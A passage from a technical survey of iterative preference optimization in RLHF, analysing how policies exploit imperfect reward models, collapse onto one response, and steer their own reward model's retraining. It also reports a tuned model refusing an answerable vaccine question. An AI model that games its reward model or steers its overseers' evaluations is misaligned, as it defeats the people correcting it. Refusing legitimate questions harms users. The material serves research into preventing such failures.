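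It is unclear how much this oscillation reduces true reward, because no reward function can reproduce cyclic preferences. Each of the three responses wins half its comparisons against an even mixture of the three, so every policy in the cycle is equally good by that measure. But a developer has to stop at some round, and may then release a policy that nearly always gives one response, even though people would prefer one of the others to it 80 percent of the time.

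### How an error moves the resting point

Preferences that contain a persistent error can still give a contracting loop, but it converges to the wrong policy. Contraction also limits how far off that policy can be. Suppose the loop works with P + E instead of P, where the matrix E is the error. Let x be the log-probabilities at the correct resting point and x′ those at the resting point with the error, and call the loop gain L. One more round with the faulty preferences leaves x′ where it is. One round with the correct preferences would take x′ to a point at most L · ‖x′ − x‖ from x. The results of these two rounds differ by at most η‖E‖. Together,

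‖x′ − x‖ ≤ L · ‖x′ − x‖ + η‖E‖, so ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ η‖E‖ / (1 − L).

This bound follows directly from Chen and colleagues' contraction and uses the same norms, but it is not one of their theorems. The numerator limits the error's effect on one round, much like the earlier result about small changes in a reward model. The loop can multiply that effect by up to 1/(1 − L), because the same error pushes in the same direction every round.

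In the cyclic example at η = 1, the loop gain is at most 0.76. If labelers favor the third response by an extra 10 percentage points against both others, ‖E‖ is 0.14. The bound then allows the log-probabilities to move by up to 0.59, but they move by only 0.16, which raises the third response's probability from 0.33 to 0.37.

The medical example shows the effect a large error can have. The reference policy also serves as π₀, with η = 10, α = 0.5 and λ = 0.1. In one loop, the labelers' preferences follow the true rewards through the Bradley–Terry model. In the other, C's confident tone misleads the labelers into judging C as though its reward were 2, so they choose C over B 73 percent of the time instead of 12 percent.

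| | Limit on loop gain | A | B | C | Mean true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | – | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.40 |
| At rest, correct preferences | 0.75 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.00 | 0.99 |
| At rest, C overrated | 0.75 | 0.00 | 0.16 | 0.84 | −0.69 |

The theorem guarantees that both loops settle, with the same gain. The spectral norm depends on how strong the preferences are, not on whether they are right, and the error changes only the ranking of the responses. The loop with the error therefore still settles, but in the wrong place, as the biased thermostat does.

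The error bound distinguishes the two loops, but it is far too loose to be useful here. ‖E‖ is 0.87, so the bound allows a shift of 35, while the actual shift is 9.9. A shift of s can change the probability of any event by at most 0.35s, so a bound above about 2.8 is uninformative. To guarantee a mean true reward within 0.2 of the correct loop's, ‖E‖ would have to be below 0.007, which would require errors under half a percentage point in each of the two comparisons that involve C. Estimating a preference that precisely takes thousands of labels per pair, and those labels would still contain the labelers' bias.

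### Many possible responses

The spectral norm is also a problem for language models because it can grow with the number of responses. If labelers agree unanimously on a full ranking of N responses, the norm is about N/π for large N. With 1,000 responses, α = 0.5 and λ = 1, the theorem would then require η below about 0.003, which is a KL weight of more than 300. Since rewards here lie between 0 and 1, a policy trained with that weight would hardly move.

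The dependence on N, the number of responses, disappears if we define the distance d between two policies as the largest difference in their log-odds over all pairs of responses. The total variation distance, which is the largest difference in the probability of any event, is then at most d/4. Moving that much probability among the opponents changes the gap between two responses' win rates by at most twice as much, or d/2. The loop gain is therefore at most α + ηλ/2, and the loop contracts if this bound is below 1.

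In this measure, an error of at most ε in every preference probability moves the resting log-odds by at most 2ηε/(1 − α − ηλ/2). With α = 0.5, η = 0.5 and λ = 1, an error of 5 percentage points moves them by at most 0.2. This bound is usable even for a model with billions of possible responses, if the error is that small for every pair.

However, a fully on-policy loop that meets this condition cannot go far. When the policy has come to rest, π_(t+1) equals π_t, and the update becomes

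log π = log π_ref + [η/(1 − α)] · Pμ + constant.

The condition at λ = 1 requires η/(1 − α) to be below 2. Since win rates lie between 0 and 1, the loop then settles on a policy less than half a nat from the fixed reference. Pinsker's inequality already keeps the mean true reward of such a policy within half its range of the starting value, with no assumption about the labels. The policies in the gold-model experiments moved much further than half a nat.

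A smaller λ allows a larger η. The medical example meets the spectral-norm condition at η = 10 because only a tenth of its compared responses come from the current policy. But a loop with little on-policy data is nearly open, which makes it both stable and slow to learn about the responses that tuning has made common.

### Collapse onto one response

When preferences are consistent, the loop does not cycle, but it may concentrate on a single response. Chen and colleagues call preferences strongly transitive if people agree on a ranking and, for any three responses, prefer the highest to the lowest at least as often as they prefer the highest to the middle or the middle to the lowest. Bradley–Terry preferences always have this property. They prove that under a slightly stricter condition, with α = 1, the policy converges to the top response alone and its entropy, a measure of randomness, falls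 to zero. This happens even if a diverse fixed policy supplies some of the responses in every round.

With α below 1, the policy stays somewhat random, but possibly very little. By the resting-point formula, refreshing the reference has the same effect as lowering the KL weight from β to (1 − α)β. Suppose the top response's win rate is 10 points above the runner-up's and β is 0.1. With a fixed reference, this lead multiplies the odds of the top response over the runner-up by e, or about 2.7. With α = 0.9, it multiplies them by e¹⁰, or about 22,000. This is a 10-nat change in the log-odds, but once the policy has settled, it differs from its latest reference by only 1 nat.

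Chen and colleagues conclude that a more diverse reference cannot fundamentally prevent the concentration, since later rounds dilute its influence. For α below 1, however, the original reference's log-odds remain in the resting-point formula at full weight. If that reference favored the runner-up by 12 nats, the runner-up would still be ahead at α = 0.9. Chen and colleagues' proof requires a reference that does not rank the responses against people's preferences.

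Collapse can happen without exploitation. If the labels are right, the surviving response is the best one, and the mean true reward is as high as it can be. Even then, users get less variety, and new comparisons provide little new information because they involve mostly identical answers. If the labels overrate a response, collapse spreads that mistake to nearly every answer. Wolf and colleagues saw collapse and exploitation together in the policies they carried over between rounds.

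On-policy sampling can also improve the final choice. Suppose people prefer X to Y 55 percent of the time, X to Z 55 percent of the time, and Y to Z 95 percent of the time. When labelers compare evenly sampled responses, Y has a win rate of 0.63 and X only 0.53, because Y beats Z so often. One round of IPO with an even reference therefore favors Y. If the loop continues with on-policy data and α = 1, Z disappears from the comparisons and the policy eventually settles on X. Chen and colleagues prove that no fixed sampling distribution always ranks first the response that a majority prefers to every alternative, but that for any given preferences some distribution does.

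They tested the theory on HelpSteer, an NVIDIA dataset in which people score responses on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. For each prompt, they took four responses and built a preference matrix by comparing each pair on a randomly chosen attribute. This gave 4,924 strongly transitive matrices and 118 cyclic ones, and they ran the update 3,000 times on each. A larger α or ηλ increased the average oscillation in the cyclic cases and drove the final entropy toward zero in the transitive ones.

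These runs apply the formula to realistic preferences but train no language model. The random choice of attributes also helps create the cycles, so their frequency here does not show how often real labelers would produce cycles. The same patterns appeared when each preference came from only five simulated votes, although the timing and size of the swings varied from run to run. Those votes stayed the same throughout each run, so the runs leave out the fresh labeling noise of a real loop.

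### Anchoring the loop with reference data

Developers can also stabilize a loop by mixing fixed data into every round. *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation* (Zhao, Fu and Pham, 2025) analyzes a model that learns by imitation instead of by optimizing a reward. In each round, the model produces K candidates, and a person picks one with probability proportional to exp(reward) times a random factor for individual taste. The next model trains on a mixture of these picks and data from a fixed reference distribution, where ω is the share from the reference.

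If two models differ by a total variation distance d, the distributions of their sets of K candidates differ by at most K · d, and so do the distributions of the picks. Mixing in a fraction ω of reference data multiplies this bound by 1 − ω, so the loop gain is at most K(1 − ω). The gain is below 1 when ω is more than 1 − 1/K (50 percent for K = 2, 75 percent for K = 4). The loop then converges to the same distribution from any starting point.

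This theorem comes with a bound on the effect of reward error. If the reward behind people's choices is wrong by at most ε for every response, the distribution stays within

ε · L / (4(1 − L)), where L = K(1 − ω),

of its error-free course, however many rounds follow. With K = 4, ω = 0.8 and ε = 0.1, L is 0.8 and the drift is at most 0.1. The mean true reward can therefore fall short of the error-free loop's by at most a tenth of the reward's range. This is a bound on true reward that holds across retraining, which is what a developer wants, though ε is again the largest error on any response, which nobody can measure.

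The mixture alone gives a cruder guarantee. If 80 percent of every model's training data come from the same source, two such models can never differ by more than 0.2, whatever the choosers do. With these settings, the theorem gives a tighter bound only when ε is below 0.2. In the medical example, the error is 3 for C and 0 elsewhere. Shifting all rewards by a constant lowers ε to 1.5 without changing any choices. The theorem then limits drift only to 1.5, a bound larger than any possible drift, while the mixture limits it to 0.2.

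The same mixture limits the benefit. With ω = 0.8, the mean true reward in the medical example cannot fall below 0.12, even if people always choose C, or rise above 0.52, even if they always choose B. Zhao and colleagues prove that, without reward error, the loop improves on the starting model when that model is also the reference. They measure improvement by the average of exp(reward), which can rise while the mean reward falls. For example, replacing a response worth 1 with an even chance of one worth 2 or −3 raises the average of exp(reward) from 2.7 to 3.7 but lowers the mean reward from 1 to −0.5.

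Without any reference data, the loop converges to the responses with the highest reward, and arbitrarily small errors can change which ones those are. If some responses score within ε of the best, an error of size ε can put them on top, and the loop then converges to entirely different responses. Some reference data is therefore necessary, but the required amount may be much smaller than 1 − 1/K. Zhao and colleagues leave open whether the loop converges below that threshold. In the limit of infinitely many candidates, they prove convergence for any positive ω, provided that the reference gives the best responses some probability and rewards have a lower limit. Since 1 − 1/K approaches 100 percent in the same limit, the threshold probably reflects the method of proof more than the loop itself.

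### When the model shapes its own data

The same questions arise in performative prediction, where a model's predictions influence the outcomes that later models learn from, as with credit scores, traffic forecasts and video recommendations. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) reviews the distinction between performatively stable and performatively optimal models. A model is stable if retraining on the data it causes returns the same model. It is optimal if no other model would do better when each is judged on the data it would cause. Repeated retraining can converge to a stable model, but that model may not be optimal. Earlier theorems guarantee convergence when the model's influence on the data is small compared with the curvature of the loss, which is another small-gain condition.

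Hardt's own results allow a large influence. Suppose a platform predicts how long people will watch a video, and promotes the videos with high predictions. The average watch time is then a · q + b · f, where q is the video's quality, f is the current prediction, and a and b are the strengths of the two effects. Retraining with a squared loss and a penalty δ on large predictions gives

f_(t+1) = (a · q + b · f_t) / (1 + δ).

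The loop gain is b/(1 + δ), so a large enough penalty makes the loop contract however strong the feedback is. The predictions settle at a · q/(1 + δ − b). If watch time is 10 percent quality and 90 percent promotion, they converge to q even without a penalty. With a still at 0.1, b = 3 and δ = 6, they converge to 0.025q, which has the wrong scale but still ranks the videos correctly. Hardt calls q a stable signal because it is the part of the outcome that doesn't depend on the model.

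A signal can be biased even if the model's predictions don't affect it. If viewers always watch long videos for longer, whatever the platform predicts, then q is quality plus a taste for length. Retraining removes the errors that the model introduced but keeps all of the taste for length. Labelers who always prefer long answers have the same effect on preference optimization.

The ranking can also go wrong if some items respond more strongly to promotion than others. For example, suppose a = 1, one video has quality 1 and feedback 0.5, and another has quality 0.8 and feedback 0.8. Without a penalty, the predictions settle at 2 and 4, so the worse video ranks first. With δ = 9, they settle at 0.105 and 0.087, which restores the right order. In this case the penalty improves the resting point as well as the stability, because it reduces the feedback's share of the result.

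Hardt applies the idea to language models that train on their own output. If a fraction λ of each round's training text comes from the latest model and the rest is real, the gap between the model and the real text is multiplied by λ each round. Even with 95 percent synthetic text, the gap halves every 14 rounds. It closes far more slowly if developers keep all earlier synthetic text in the training pool. If each addition to that pool is 10 percent real text, halving the gap takes about 1,000 times as many rounds as have already passed. Wolf and colleagues found an advantage in pooling, which is consistent with this result because their pool held fresh judgments from the gold model and not text for the policy to imitate.

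### A loop with no outside signal

A loop can also run without labelers, as in self-rewarding training, where a language model judges its own responses and trains on the verdicts. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves convergence for a version in which a response's reward is the log of the probability that the current model gives it, and the reference is refreshed every round.

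They measure progress by the average of 1/p, where p is the probability the model gives its favorite response to a prompt. A value of 1 means complete confidence. They show that the loop contracts this quantity, so the influence of a poor starting model fades exponentially with the number of rounds. With n samples per round, the share of prompts on which the final model is still unsure of its favorite falls roughly as 1/√n. The bound also depends on the model's lowest confidence in any round, which they assume stays above zero.

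This theorem does not include true reward. Fu and colleagues describe the early rounds as making the model consistent with itself rather than fitting it to outside preferences. That can help where the model's most likely answer is usually correct, and they cite experiments on reasoning tasks in which this kind of reward did better than trained reward models.

With exact optimization, each round raises every probability to the power 1 + η and rescales. In the medical example, the reference policy gives the curt answer A a probability of 0.50 and the careful answer B a probability of 0.45. After five rounds at η = 1, A's probability has risen to 0.97, and the mean true reward has fallen from 0.40 to 0.03.

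## What happens when the reward model learns from the policy it judges?

Like the loop in iterative preference optimization, an adaptive controller learns from data that its own actions produce. It can perform perfectly while its estimates of the system stay wrong. Such errors are harmless in a thermostat but can do damage in an optimizer.

### Good control with wrong estimates

Many adaptive controllers use certainty equivalence, which means estimating the unknown parameters, acting as if the estimates were exact, and then updating them. Iterative preference optimization does the same, with the reward model as the estimate.

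Suppose a room's temperature each hour is a + b · h, where h is the heat supplied, a is 10 degrees and b is 0.5 degrees per unit of heat. The thermostat starts with estimates of 12 for a and 0.3 for b. Each hour it supplies the heat that its estimates predict will bring the room to 20 degrees, then changes the estimates by the smallest amount that would have made that prediction correct. The room goes to 23.3 degrees, then 19.4, then 20.2, and settles at 20. The estimates settle at about 12.0 and 0.40. Both are wrong, but together they predict the right temperature at 20 units of heat, the amount now in use, as does every pair with a + 20b = 20.

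A Lyapunov function shows why the temperature settles. Each update reduces the squared distance between the estimates and the true values by

(prediction error)² / (1 + h²).

The distance cannot fall below zero, so the prediction errors must shrink to zero if the heat stays bounded. But the distance stops falling once the predictions are right, even if it is still above zero. If someone now raises the target to 25 degrees, the thermostat supplies 32.5 units of heat and the room overshoots to 26.3.

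The estimates are guaranteed to be correct only if the inputs are also persistently exciting, meaning they keep varying enough to tell the parameters apart. In this room, the variance of the heat over every time window of some fixed length must stay above a fixed positive number. Once the loop settles, it no longer meets this condition because its heat is constant.

A thermostat only has to predict correctly at one level of heat, because someone else chose its target. An optimizer has to select its own target, so it needs accurate estimates of the value of every alternative, including those it never tries.

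### Rewards the policy never tests

The medical example has room for the same ambiguity. Give each response a score for correctness and one for length: 0 and 0 for the curt answer A, 1 and 1 for the careful answer B, and −1 and 2 for the long, wrong answer C. Let the reward model be

reward = u · correctness + v · length.

The true reward has u = 1 and v = 0, and the proxy reward from the first section has u = 0 and v = 1.

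If every labeled pair compares A with B, the labels determine only the difference between them, u + v = 1. Any u and v with that sum fit the data perfectly, even with unlimited labels. C is worth 2 − 3u, which can therefore be any number, and measuring accuracy on the current policy's responses can't identify the right one.

Borkar and Varaiya (1979), in *Adaptive control of Markov chains, I*, proved the general result for systems that move randomly between states, with probabilities that depend on the controller's actions and an unknown parameter. At each step, the controller picks the most likely parameter and applies the control law assigned to it. Its estimate converges to a parameter that correctly predicts the system under the actions the controller ends up taking, but that parameter may not be the true one. Control theorists call this closed-loop identification. Mete, Singh and colleagues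 (2020), in *Reward Biased Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Reinforcement Learning*, contrast this result with an earlier theorem by Mandl, which guarantees convergence to the true parameter if every two candidates make different predictions for every state and action. The reward models above fail that condition because they all agree about A and B.

Kumar and Becker noticed in 1982 that the errors remaining in the final estimate never make it overstate the best attainable average reward. Let J*(estimate) be the best average reward attainable according to the estimate, and J*(truth) the best actually attainable. In the limit, the estimate is right about the policy in use, so J*(estimate) equals what that policy really earns, which cannot exceed J*(truth).

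This is good news about exploitation. If a reward model overrates C, the policy learns to produce C, and labelers then correct the error. The errors that remain are underestimates. For example, suppose a short, exactly right answer D, with correctness 2 and length 0, replaces C. The model that scores only length gives D a 0, although its true reward is 2. If the reference policy gives B a probability of 0.45 and D a probability of 0.01, the policy at β = 0.1 produces D about once in a million responses, so labelers will practically never see it.

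The argument holds only if the candidates include the true parameter, the data is unlimited and the estimate uses all of it. It also doesn't bound exploitation before the limit. The discussion below is mostly about loops that fail one of these conditions.

### Exploring on purpose

Kumar and Becker's remedy was to bias the estimate toward parameters that promise more. As Mete and colleagues describe it, the controller maximizes, in one version,

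log-likelihood of the data + w(t) · J*(parameter),

where w(t) grows without limit but more slowly than the number of steps t. The growth ensures that J* at the limit is at least J*(truth). The slowness keeps the estimate correct about the policy in use, so that policy really earns J* at the limit, and it cannot earn more than J*(truth). The two must therefore be equal, and the policy is optimal.

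With answers A, B and D, and u and v each limited to between −1 and 2, the bias selects u = 2 and v = −1, which makes D worth 4. The policy then tries D, and labelers prefer it to B by a margin of 1 instead of the predicted 3, so only u = 1 and v = 0 still fit. *Optimistic World Models* (2026) uses the same bias in deep reinforcement learning because a model and its policy can otherwise be consistent with each other and still be suboptimal.

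Mei, Goshvadi and colleagues (2024), in *Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization*, bring this idea to language models. They subtract w · J*(r) from the reward model's loss, where J*(r) is the highest value of E[r] − β · KL that any policy can reach. Since comparisons leave a constant undetermined for each prompt, a reward model could raise J* just by adding a constant to every score. They rule this out by requiring an average reward of zero under a fixed calibration policy. The exact solution for the best policy π_r then gives

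J*(r) = −β · E_cal[log(π_r / π_ref)].

Substituting this into the loss gives an objective for the policy alone:

(DPO loss) + w · β · E_cal[log π(y | x)].

The extra term pushes the policy away from the calibration policy's responses. For training on a fixed dataset, Mei and colleagues reverse its sign, which turns optimism into pessimism and gives the fine-tuning term that Liu, Lu and colleagues derived from an adversary. If the calibration policy is the reference, J*(r) equals β · KL(π_ref ‖ π_r), so the optimistic version favors whichever reward model would move the policy furthest from the reference, while every guarantee based on the KL penalty depends on the policy staying close to it.

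The table shows the next round of the medical example at β = 0.5, with only A–B labels, u between 0 and 1, and a small w.

| Choice of reward model | Reward assigned to C | Probability of C | Mean true reward | New pairs comparing B with C, per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | 2 | 0.42 | 0.09 | 420 |
| Pessimistic | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.78 | 83 |

The pessimistic model leaves C at its reference probability. The optimistic one collects five times as much evidence about C, but only by exploiting C. *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (2025) similarly describes the bonus as overestimating uncertain rewards so that the policy will try uncertain responses. The conflict is less serious if developers use the optimistic policy only to gather comparisons and release a pessimistic one.

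Mei and colleagues prove that the total shortfall over T rounds, with one comparison per round, grows no faster than

exp(2C + C/β) · √(κ · d · T),

apart from logarithmic factors. Here d is the number of reward parameters, C limits their overall size, and κ is the largest ratio of calibration to reference probability. The average shortfall per round thus goes to zero, but extremely slowly. With C = 1, β = 0.1 and κ = 1, the exponential is about 163,000. Even with a single parameter, and ignoring the logarithms and constants, the average falls below 1 only after 26 billion comparisons. The theorem also assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features.

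In small simulated problems, the optimistic method lost slightly more than the standard one over the first 100 rounds but less in the long run. With a 7-billion-parameter chat model, it scored 22.5, 21.8 and 22.2 percent over three rounds on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark in which a language model compares responses. Iterative DPO scored 20.5, 22.1 and 22.2 percent, so exploration produced a higher score only in the first round. The pessimistic version had a clearer effect on multiple-choice science questions, where its accuracy held steady while DPO's dropped considerably after 1,000 training steps.

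### When the model leaves something out

More data cannot identify the true system if no setting of the model's parameters describes it. Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1985), in *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, showed that adaptive controllers can then fail badly. The stability proofs of the time assumed that the designer knew an upper limit on the plant's complexity and, in the digital versions, exactly how many sampling periods separate an action from its effect. But real plants also have fast, faint responses that no practical model includes.

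Their test plant had a simple, slow part that the controller's model could match and a fast, heavily damped part that it could not. The controller adjusted two gains. With a constant target and a small oscillating disturbance, the output appeared to settle into a small, steady oscillation, but one of the gains kept drifting until the system became unstable. A constant disturbance eventually had the same effect. Making the disturbance smaller only delayed the failure. The time to instability is inversely proportional to the square of the disturbance that remains in the output, so halving that remainder quadruples the time.

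The adaptive thermostat gives a sense of where the square comes from. If a disturbance d shifts the measured temperature, each update changes the squared distance from the true parameters by

(d² − x²) / (1 + h²),

where x is the part of the prediction error that comes from wrong estimates. Once the estimates predict well, x is small, and the updates mostly fit the disturbance.

Reward models face a similar risk when a policy has concentrated on a few kinds of answer. Two responses whose true rewards differ by 0.1 split labelers 52.5 to 47.5, so labels on such pairs are nearly random. Refitting the reward model to these labels can change how it scores other responses without visibly reducing its accuracy on current ones. This is an analogy, since the instability Rohrs and colleagues described depends on physical dynamics that a reward model doesn't have.

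In a commentary published with the paper, Åström explains that when the target is constant, the system can rest anywhere on a line of parameter values, and disturbances push the parameters along it. For the thermostat, that line was a + 20b = 20. Åström advises monitoring the excitation and, when it is too weak, adding test signals or stopping adaptation, under the rule "don't fit a model to bad data". A later remedy confines the parameters to a fixed region. In *Trustable Autonomous Systems Using Adaptive Control*, Matsutani, Annaswamy and colleagues prove that this makes adaptive control robust to unmodeled dynamics for linear plants whose full state can be measured.

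### A policy that anticipates retraining

Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, analyze the feedback between policy and reward model directly. They treat it as a Stackelberg game, in which a leader moves first and a follower responds. The policy, with parameters θ, is the leader. The reward model is the follower, and it responds with the parameters φ*(θ) that best fit labels on the policy's responses. The leader's payoff is

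F(θ) = J(θ, φ*(θ)),

where J is the usual objective, mean proxy reward minus β · KL. By the chain rule, its gradient has two parts:

dF/dθ = ∂J/∂θ + (∂J/∂φ) · (dφ*/dθ).

PPO and similar algorithms follow only the policy gradient, ∂J/∂θ, which treats the reward model as fixed. The full gradient also includes a steering term, which accounts for how a change in the policy will change the next reward model. Gauthier and colleagues show that including this term amounts to adding a bonus to each response's reward. The bonus is the amount by which extra training on that response would raise the reward model's average score for the policy's responses.

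The full gradient can protect true reward because of closed-loop identification. If the retrained reward model fits the policy's own responses perfectly, the mean proxy reward after retraining equals the mean true reward, and F becomes the true objective. In the medical example, with A fixed at 0, if the policy always gave C, the retrained model would score C at −1. Training that accounted for this would steer the policy away from C without the policy exploiting it first.

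That protection weakens when the reward model fits poorly. A foresighted policy still maximizes the reward model's score, so it benefits whenever its responses cause the retrained model to overrate it. Gauthier and colleagues acknowledge that such responses receive a positive bonus. Foresight also cannot correct for labelers' taste for flattery, since the retrained model would correctly predict that taste.

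They use the term "alignment collapse" for the failure of the short-sighted policy. The explanation in their appendix is more convincing than the one in their abstract. According to the appendix, by the time retraining corrects one overestimate, the policy has moved to responses that the reward model has not yet learned to judge. The abstract attributes the collapse to feedback that reinforces the errors being exploited, but honest labels on an overrated response should lower its score.

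The derivation assumes that the reward model's loss is strongly convex, meaning it curves upward by at least a fixed amount in every direction. The reward model then has exactly one best fit, which changes smoothly with the policy. The two-parameter reward model breaks this assumption when all labels compare A with B, because its loss is flat along the line u + v = 1. A small penalty on large parameters would restore a unique fit, u = v = 0.5, but the resulting score of 0.5 for C would come from the penalty and not from any label. Gauthier and colleagues checked the assumption at 81 points in their own neural-network simulation, and it failed at all of them.

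Their remedy, foresighted policy optimization, adds an approximation of the steering term to the objective. The exact term requires inverting a matrix of second derivatives with a row for every reward-model parameter. They replace this matrix with the identity and consider only how training on a response would change that response's own score. For a reward model trained with squared error, the correction is

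−γ · (proxy reward − true reward) · g,

where γ sets its strength and g is the squared length of the gradient of the response's score with respect to φ. It lowers the reward of overrated responses and raises that of underrated ones.

The oracle-aware version needs the true reward, so it works only in simulations with an oracle. Adding its correction to the proxy reward gives (1 − γg) · proxy + γg · true, which equals the true reward when γg is 1. This gives the policy direct access to what it is supposed to infer. The oracle-free version estimates the same error from the change in a response's score between successive reward models. If the last retraining lowered the score, this version lowers the score further, on the assumption that the response is still overrated.

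### What the correction achieved

In the main simulation, the policy chooses a point in ten-dimensional space, and the true reward is a narrow peak of height 10. The reward model is a small network with two hidden layers of 32 units. In each of 4,000 rounds, it trains on the 50 most recent samples, five of which are new. The standard policy approached the peak and then drifted away, while the oracle-aware method reached it. This pattern held across five random seeds.

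For the language-model test, Gauthier and colleagues tuned Llama-3.2-1B for 500 rounds. In each round, the policy wrote eight short answers to one prompt and was trained to imitate the highest-scoring one. Each tuned model then answered all 817 questions of TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, and a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model compared the answers.

| Comparison | Wins | Losses | Ties | Win rate without ties |
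|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle-aware vs. standard | 440 | 256 | 121 | 63% |
| Oracle-free vs. standard | 242 | 201 | 374 | 55% |
| Oracle-aware vs. oracle-free | 446 | 232 | 139 | 66% |

The middle row is the relevant one for developers, but its evidence is weak. Nearly half the comparisons were ties, and the one-sided p-value of 0.029 accounts for variation between questions but not between training runs, because each method had only one. The oracle-aware result is stronger, but that method consulted the oracle about all eight candidates in each round, while the standard method used it only to label the selected candidate.

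The oracle was an untuned copy of Llama-3.2-1B, which scored each answer by the probability it assigned to the text. The loop therefore optimized a different measure of quality from the one used in the evaluation. Some of the oracle-aware model's answers were refusals. When asked which common vaccines permanently modify DNA, it declined to answer, while the standard model correctly said that none do. The evaluation compared tuned models only with one another, so it doesn't show that standard training made the model worse than it was at the start.

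### Reweighting old labels

Developers can also adjust the reward model to the new policy without collecting new labels. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, start from the observation that when a reward model is too simple to match human preferences everywhere, its best fit depends on the responses it has to judge.

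A reward model that scores responses only by length, with reward v · length, is an extreme case. The best fit is v = 1 on pairs of A and B, because labelers prefer the longer answer, but v = −2 on pairs of B and C, because they strongly prefer the shorter one. A model fitted to the starting policy's responses is therefore wrong for later policies, even with unlimited data.

Ackermann and colleagues multiply each labeled pair's loss by an importance weight,

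[π(y_w | x) · π(y_l | x)] / [π_old(y_w | x) · π_old(y_l | x)],

where π_old is the policy that wrote the pair. Pairs that the current policy would often produce count for more, and the weighted average imitates the loss on fresh data. They alternate between refitting the reward model this way and training the policy. On summarization and chatbot tasks this outperformed PPO, DPO and two related methods.

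Ackermann and colleagues' bound on the reward model's excess loss is proportional to W, the largest weight, so a tenfold increase in W requires about a hundred times as many labels for the same bound. In the medical example, moving from the reference policy to the policy at β = 0.5 gives a pair of B and C a weight of 9.4. For a language model 10 nats from π_old, the logarithm of the weight averages 20 over pairs from the new policy, so W is at least e²⁰, or about 490 million. Flattening the weights reduces W but brings back some of the bias. Weighting also can't help with a response that appears in no labeled pair. Ackermann and colleagues caution that correcting the reward model does not guarantee that the loop reaches the best policy.

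### Why pooled retraining can still work

The medical example shows how Gauthier and colleagues' account and Wolf and colleagues' experiments can both be right, although they seem to conflict. In the experiments, retraining reduced exploitation, and pooling all the comparisons worked best. Suppose the first labels compare only A with B, and the first reward model scores by length, with v = 1. In each later round, developers refit the reward model with unlimited labels and optimize the policy at β = 0.5 from a fixed reference. The first tuned policy has a mean true reward of 0.09, and the table shows the later rounds.

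| What the reward model can represent | Comparisons it trains on | Mean true reward in later rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Length only | Newest round | Swings between 0.09 and 0.20 |
| Length only | All rounds | Settles at 0.43 |
| Length and correctness | Newest round | 0.87 |
| Length and correctness | All rounds | 0.87 |

In the first row, the policy moves to C, and retraining turns v negative. The policy then moves to the curt answer A, and the new labels, which mostly compare A with B, turn v positive again. Every round ends below the reference policy's 0.40, even though the labelers answer honestly and each refit is the best available. Importance weighting aimed at the current policy would reproduce these swings, since it approximates training on the newest comparisons. Pooling stops the swings by forcing a compromise, but a model that represents only length can produce little gain. A model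 that can represent both qualities learns the true reward as soon as C appears in its training data.

The result in the third row depends on having unlimited labels. Once the policy has learned to avoid C, only about 1 in 280 new pairs compares C with another answer, so a batch of 100 pairs would usually contain no such comparison. The labels would then no longer rule out the original mistake, and the next refit could bring it back. A pooled dataset would still contain the old comparisons.

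Gauthier and colleagues' own tests support this. Widening the reward model's hidden layers from 32 to 256 units largely eliminated the collapse. Keeping every past sample did too, although a longer window of 500 samples did not reliably help. Their language-model loop had neither protection. It trained only the final layer of the reward model, gave the reward model one new comparison per round, and carried the policy over from round to round.

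Memory cannot be the whole explanation, because Wolf and colleagues avoided the first round's collapse even without pooling. They restarted the policy from the supervised model in those runs, which removes the advantage a moving policy has over a reward model that is always one round behind. Gauthier and colleagues varied capacity and memory only in the ten-dimensional simulation, so the memory explanation is still a conjecture for language models. It does suggest that keeping old comparisons in the training set is an easy precaution, even when the current policy no longer writes responses like those in them.

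## Can a feedback rule or a stopping rule limit exploitation?

Developers can use a feedback rule to adjust the KL weight β during training instead of fixing it beforehand, and a stopping rule to end training before the true reward falls. Both rules act on quantities that developers can measure, so they limit exploitation only if those quantities are connected to true reward, which the rules themselves can't ensure.

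### Adjusting the KL weight

The controller from early RLHF that Lambert describes comes from Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*. They noticed that runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different KL divergences, which made the runs hard to compare. In some experiments they therefore set a target KL divergence and updated β by the rule

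e = (KL − target) / target, limited to between −0.2 and 0.2

new β = β · (1 + 0.1 · e).

Suppose the target is 8 nats, as in one of their experiments, and β starts at 0.1.

| Update | Measured KL | Relative error | e after the limit | New β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.1020 |
| 2 | 9 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.1033 |
| 3 | 7 | −0.125 | −0.125 | 0.1020 |

Each update changes β by at most 2 percent, so doubling it takes at least 35 updates. That is a small fraction of the whole run, which had 2 million episodes in batches of 512 or 1,024, but it is slow compared with a sudden collapse.

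Ziegler and colleagues call the rule a proportional controller because each change in β is proportional to the error. But β retains every earlier change, so control engineers would usually call this integral control, which acts on the accumulated error. Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2024) similarly note in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* that β follows the path of a Lagrange multiplier, which here is a weight on the KL penalty that rises for as long as the policy exceeds its KL limit.

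An integral controller keeps adjusting until its error is zero, but it reacts late. *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Advantage-Induced Policy Alignment* (2023) describes a PPO run with an adaptive β in which the reward began to drop midway. The policy had moved so far that the KL term dominated the reward. *Dynamic Multi-Reward Weighting for Multi-Style Controllable Generation* (2024) also used adaptive control, but the researchers still discarded every run that ended above a KL divergence of 20, because such runs tended to exploit the reward with repetitive text.

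### Proportional and derivative terms

A PID controller combines three responses to the error:

β = P · (current error) + I · (sum of errors so far) + D · (latest change in the error),

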